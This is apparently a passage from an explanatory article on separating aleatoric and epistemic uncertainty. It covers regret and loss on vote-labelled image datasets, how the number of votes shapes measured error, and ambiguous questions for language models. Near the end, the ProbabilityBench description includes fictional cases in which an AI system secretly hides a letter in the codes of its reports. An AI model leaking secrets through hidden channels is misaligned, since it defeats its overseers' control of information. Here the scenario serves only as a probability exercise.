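On most of these datasets, even the true values would have helped little, so the small improvements do not show that the methods fail to separate the uncertainties. If the true loss and the true regret rank the images in the same order, so does every weighted sum of them, and a single score is optimal for every compromise between the two. On CIFAR-10H, the rank correlation between true loss and true regret is 0.99, higher than the 0.87 mentioned earlier between true aleatoric uncertainty and true regret.

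A method can do very well on CIFAR-10H without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The evidential network had the smallest Pareto gap, 0.06, although its aleatoric and epistemic estimates had a rank correlation of 0.999. For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate even ordered the images by regret slightly better than the epistemic estimate did.

Aleatoric uncertainty and regret can both be high for the same image, partly because networks trained on one label per image tend to be overconfident, and overconfidence increases regret most where people disagree. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 99% on two images. If everyone votes "cat", the aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and the regret is 0.01 bits. If only 60% vote "cat", the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.97 bits and the regret is 1.7 bits.

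Training on the full set of votes weakens this link. In the median DCIC dataset, it lowered regret's share of the loss from 59% to 37% and the rank correlation between loss and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. On Treeversity#6, the agreement between the regret ranking and the selective prediction ranking fell from 0.98 to 0.25.

Paplhám and colleagues found both a clear difference between loss and regret and a stable ranking of the methods on only two datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6. Separate estimates could have helped on these datasets, but they reduced the gap by only 4% and 9%, leaving large gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. This is evidence that current methods do not separate the two uncertainties well, although it comes from two datasets and one network design. The researchers conclude that the field needs new datasets with repeated labels on which loss and regret differ.

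### What disagreement among voters means

If the outcome to predict is the label that another person from the same group would give, the votes are random draws from p\*(y|x), and their frequencies estimate it. If the outcome is a fact about the world, such as which animal was in front of the camera, the frequencies can be too high or too low.

The entropy of human votes can be lower or higher than the true aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose that 70% of the scenes that could have produced a certain blurred photograph contain a dog and 30% contain a cat. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.88 bits, but if voters can each choose only one label and all choose the likelier animal, the entropy of their votes is zero. Now suppose that a sharp photograph shows a kind of plankton that any specialist would recognise, but volunteers split evenly between two species. The entropy of their votes is 1 bit, but the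 true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The volunteers disagree because they don't know the species, so a method that treats their disagreement as chance counts epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

The votes can also disagree with the network's training labels. Schmarje and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images labelled "cat" for which between 4% and 100% of voters chose "cat", and for some the most common vote was another animal. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that some CIFAR-10 images with high disagreement were mislabelled and others were hard for people to recognise. A network that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have a large regret on the mislabelled images when measured against the votes.

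Careless labeling also adds disagreement. Suppose 49 people label a clear photograph "cat" and one clicks "truck" by mistake. The entropy of the votes rises from zero to 0.14 bits. If the network gave "truck" a probability of 1 in 100,000, its measured regret rises from almost zero to 0.19 bits. Because one mistake raises both the estimated aleatoric uncertainty and the measured regret, careless votes may account for part of the correlation of 0.87. Schmarje and colleagues use "noisy" and "ambiguous" as synonyms because they often cannot tell whether a mistake or a real ambiguity caused a disagreement.

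How the tags are counted also changes the "true" aleatoric uncertainty of the same images. Treeversity#1 and Treeversity#6 come from the same project and share their photographs of plants. The first keeps only the tags of people who chose exactly one, and the second allows up to six tags per person. Average agreement is 89% in the first and 67% in the second.

Still, the labelers' disagreement contains information about which classes an image resembles. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on either the votes or single labels, and tested both versions on single labels. Training on the votes lowered the log loss by 29% on CIFAR-10 images and by 38% on a collection of photographs less similar to them. The votes are a good standard for how a particular group of people labels images under particular instructions, but a weaker one for what the images show.

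### The sampling error of the votes

Even when the voters are the right people, a limited number of votes gives only an estimate of p\*. If a label's true frequency is p, the estimate from n independent votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.9 and fifty votes, this is √(0.09/50) = 0.042.

The error raises every predictor's measured regret on average. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.9 and the network predicts exactly that. Its true regret under squared error for that class is zero, but its measured regret, the squared distance between 0.9 and the observed frequency, averages 0.0018. True regrets near 0.002 are therefore hard to distinguish from sampling error.

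| Votes per image | Standard error at p = 0.9 | Average measured regret of a perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.018 |
| 15 | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.00009 |

An evaluator can make the measured regret right on average by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the observed frequency and n is the number of votes. If 90% of people would vote "cat" and the network gives "cat" a probability of 85%, the true regret is 0.0025, but the corrected estimate from fifty votes has a standard deviation of about 0.005, twice the regret itself. Averaging over 10,000 such images reduces the standard deviation to about 0.00005. Fifty votes per image are therefore enough to measure the average regret precisely, but not to rank images whose regret is small. They are also enough to identify serious errors. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 1% for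 the same image, the regret would be 0.79.

Under log loss, having too few votes also shifts some of the measured uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic. If the true frequency is 0.9, five people all agree 59% of the time, and the entropy of their votes is then zero. The entropy of five votes averages 0.32 bits, while the true entropy is 0.47. The expected loss of the network's prediction is linear in the frequencies, so five votes still estimate the total loss correctly on average. The missing 0.15 bits therefore appear as regret, even for a perfect prediction. With fifty votes, the shift is only about 0.015 bits.

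This weakens the evidence from the datasets with few votes. Benthic has between four and five votes per image, and Pig, one of the two datasets on which loss and regret clearly differ, has about seven. At a frequency of 0.65, seven votes give a standard error of 0.18. Some of the large gap between the methods and the best rule on Pig may therefore come from sampling noise in the votes, which no method can predict. Treeversity#6 has 35 votes per image, which give a standard error of 0.08 at the same frequency, so its result is more reliable.

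### Ambiguous questions for language models

Language models raise the same problem, because many questions have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose a question has two equally good answers. A model that gives each of them half the time has an entropy of 1 bit and no regret. A model that gives one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% has an entropy of 0.08 bits and a regret of 2.3 bits. If entropy is used to measure ignorance, the second model wrongly appears to be the better one.

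This difficulty disappears when each question has exactly one right answer, because the aleatoric uncertainty is then zero and any spread in the model's answers comes from a lack of knowledge. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually test uncertainty estimates for language models on such questions. They explain theoretically why the estimates work well on these questions and get worse on ambiguous ones.

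Testing the separation requires answer distributions, which earlier datasets lacked. *Answering Ambiguous Questions via Iterative Prompting* (2023) describes how annotators built one such dataset, AmbigQA, by searching Wikipedia for as many answers as possible to each of 14,042 questions. They found 2.2 answers per question on average, but a list of answers does not show how probable each one is. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) works around this by treating the answers that earlier annotators gave to the same questions as samples of what the askers meant. *MAQA* (2024) collects questions that each require several answers, so it also provides lists.

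Tomov and colleagues added answer distributions to both datasets and called the results MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They estimated each answer's probability from how often it occurs in text together with the facts in the question. On these questions, current uncertainty estimates did little better than chance.

The result is convincing as a warning, since an estimate that works only when aleatoric uncertainty is zero does not separate it from epistemic uncertainty. But the constructed truth has the same weakness as the votes. How often two facts occur together in text shows what people write about, which may not be what the person asking wanted to know, and a rarely mentioned answer can be as correct as a popular one.

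*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) suggests having the model answer with a probability distribution, for example an 80% chance of sun tomorrow, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain. The spread within one answer then expresses aleatoric uncertainty, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two answers are. Checking the percentages still requires the true distribution.

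*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the process behind each text, so the true probabilities don't have to be estimated. Models read short memos about fictional cases and predict whether a journal accepts a paper, a company defaults or an AI system leaks a secret. A fixed rule determines the outcome, but the memo leaves out some of the facts, so summing over the possible values of the missing facts gives the exact probability.

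In the leak cases, the secret is one letter of the alphabet. The AI system writes reports with random 16-letter codes, and half the time it replaces one letter of the code with the secret letter. The position of that letter depends on the type of report. Suppose the memo says that the secret is a letter from a to h, and the letter at the relevant position is h. If the system leaked the secret, the chance of an h there is 1/8. If it did not, the chance is 1/26. The probability of a leak is therefore (1/8)/(1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34, or about 0.76.

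Because the probabilities are exact, the divergence between them and a model's prediction is the model's true regret under log loss, with no voting error. Giving a model more information did not always lower its regret. As the number of labelled example memos increased from zero to 50, GPT-5.6 Luna's regret on the journal cases rose from 0.199 to 0.411 nats, although its results varied a lot between runs. The regret of Jev, a model built for making decisions, fell from 0.248 to 0.203 nats.

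Dai and colleagues also used the simulation to measure the effect of having few labels, applying the k-label method of Ahdritz and colleagues to groups of memos. With few labels per memo, the predicted spread matched the spread of the label frequencies well but remained far from the spread of the true probabilities. This gap narrowed as k grew. An evaluator who had only the labels could have mistaken the good match for a correct second-order distribution. The benchmark has so far scored only the models' overall probabilities, but it could also test how well a language model separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since it provides the true aleatoric uncertainty and the true regret for every memo.
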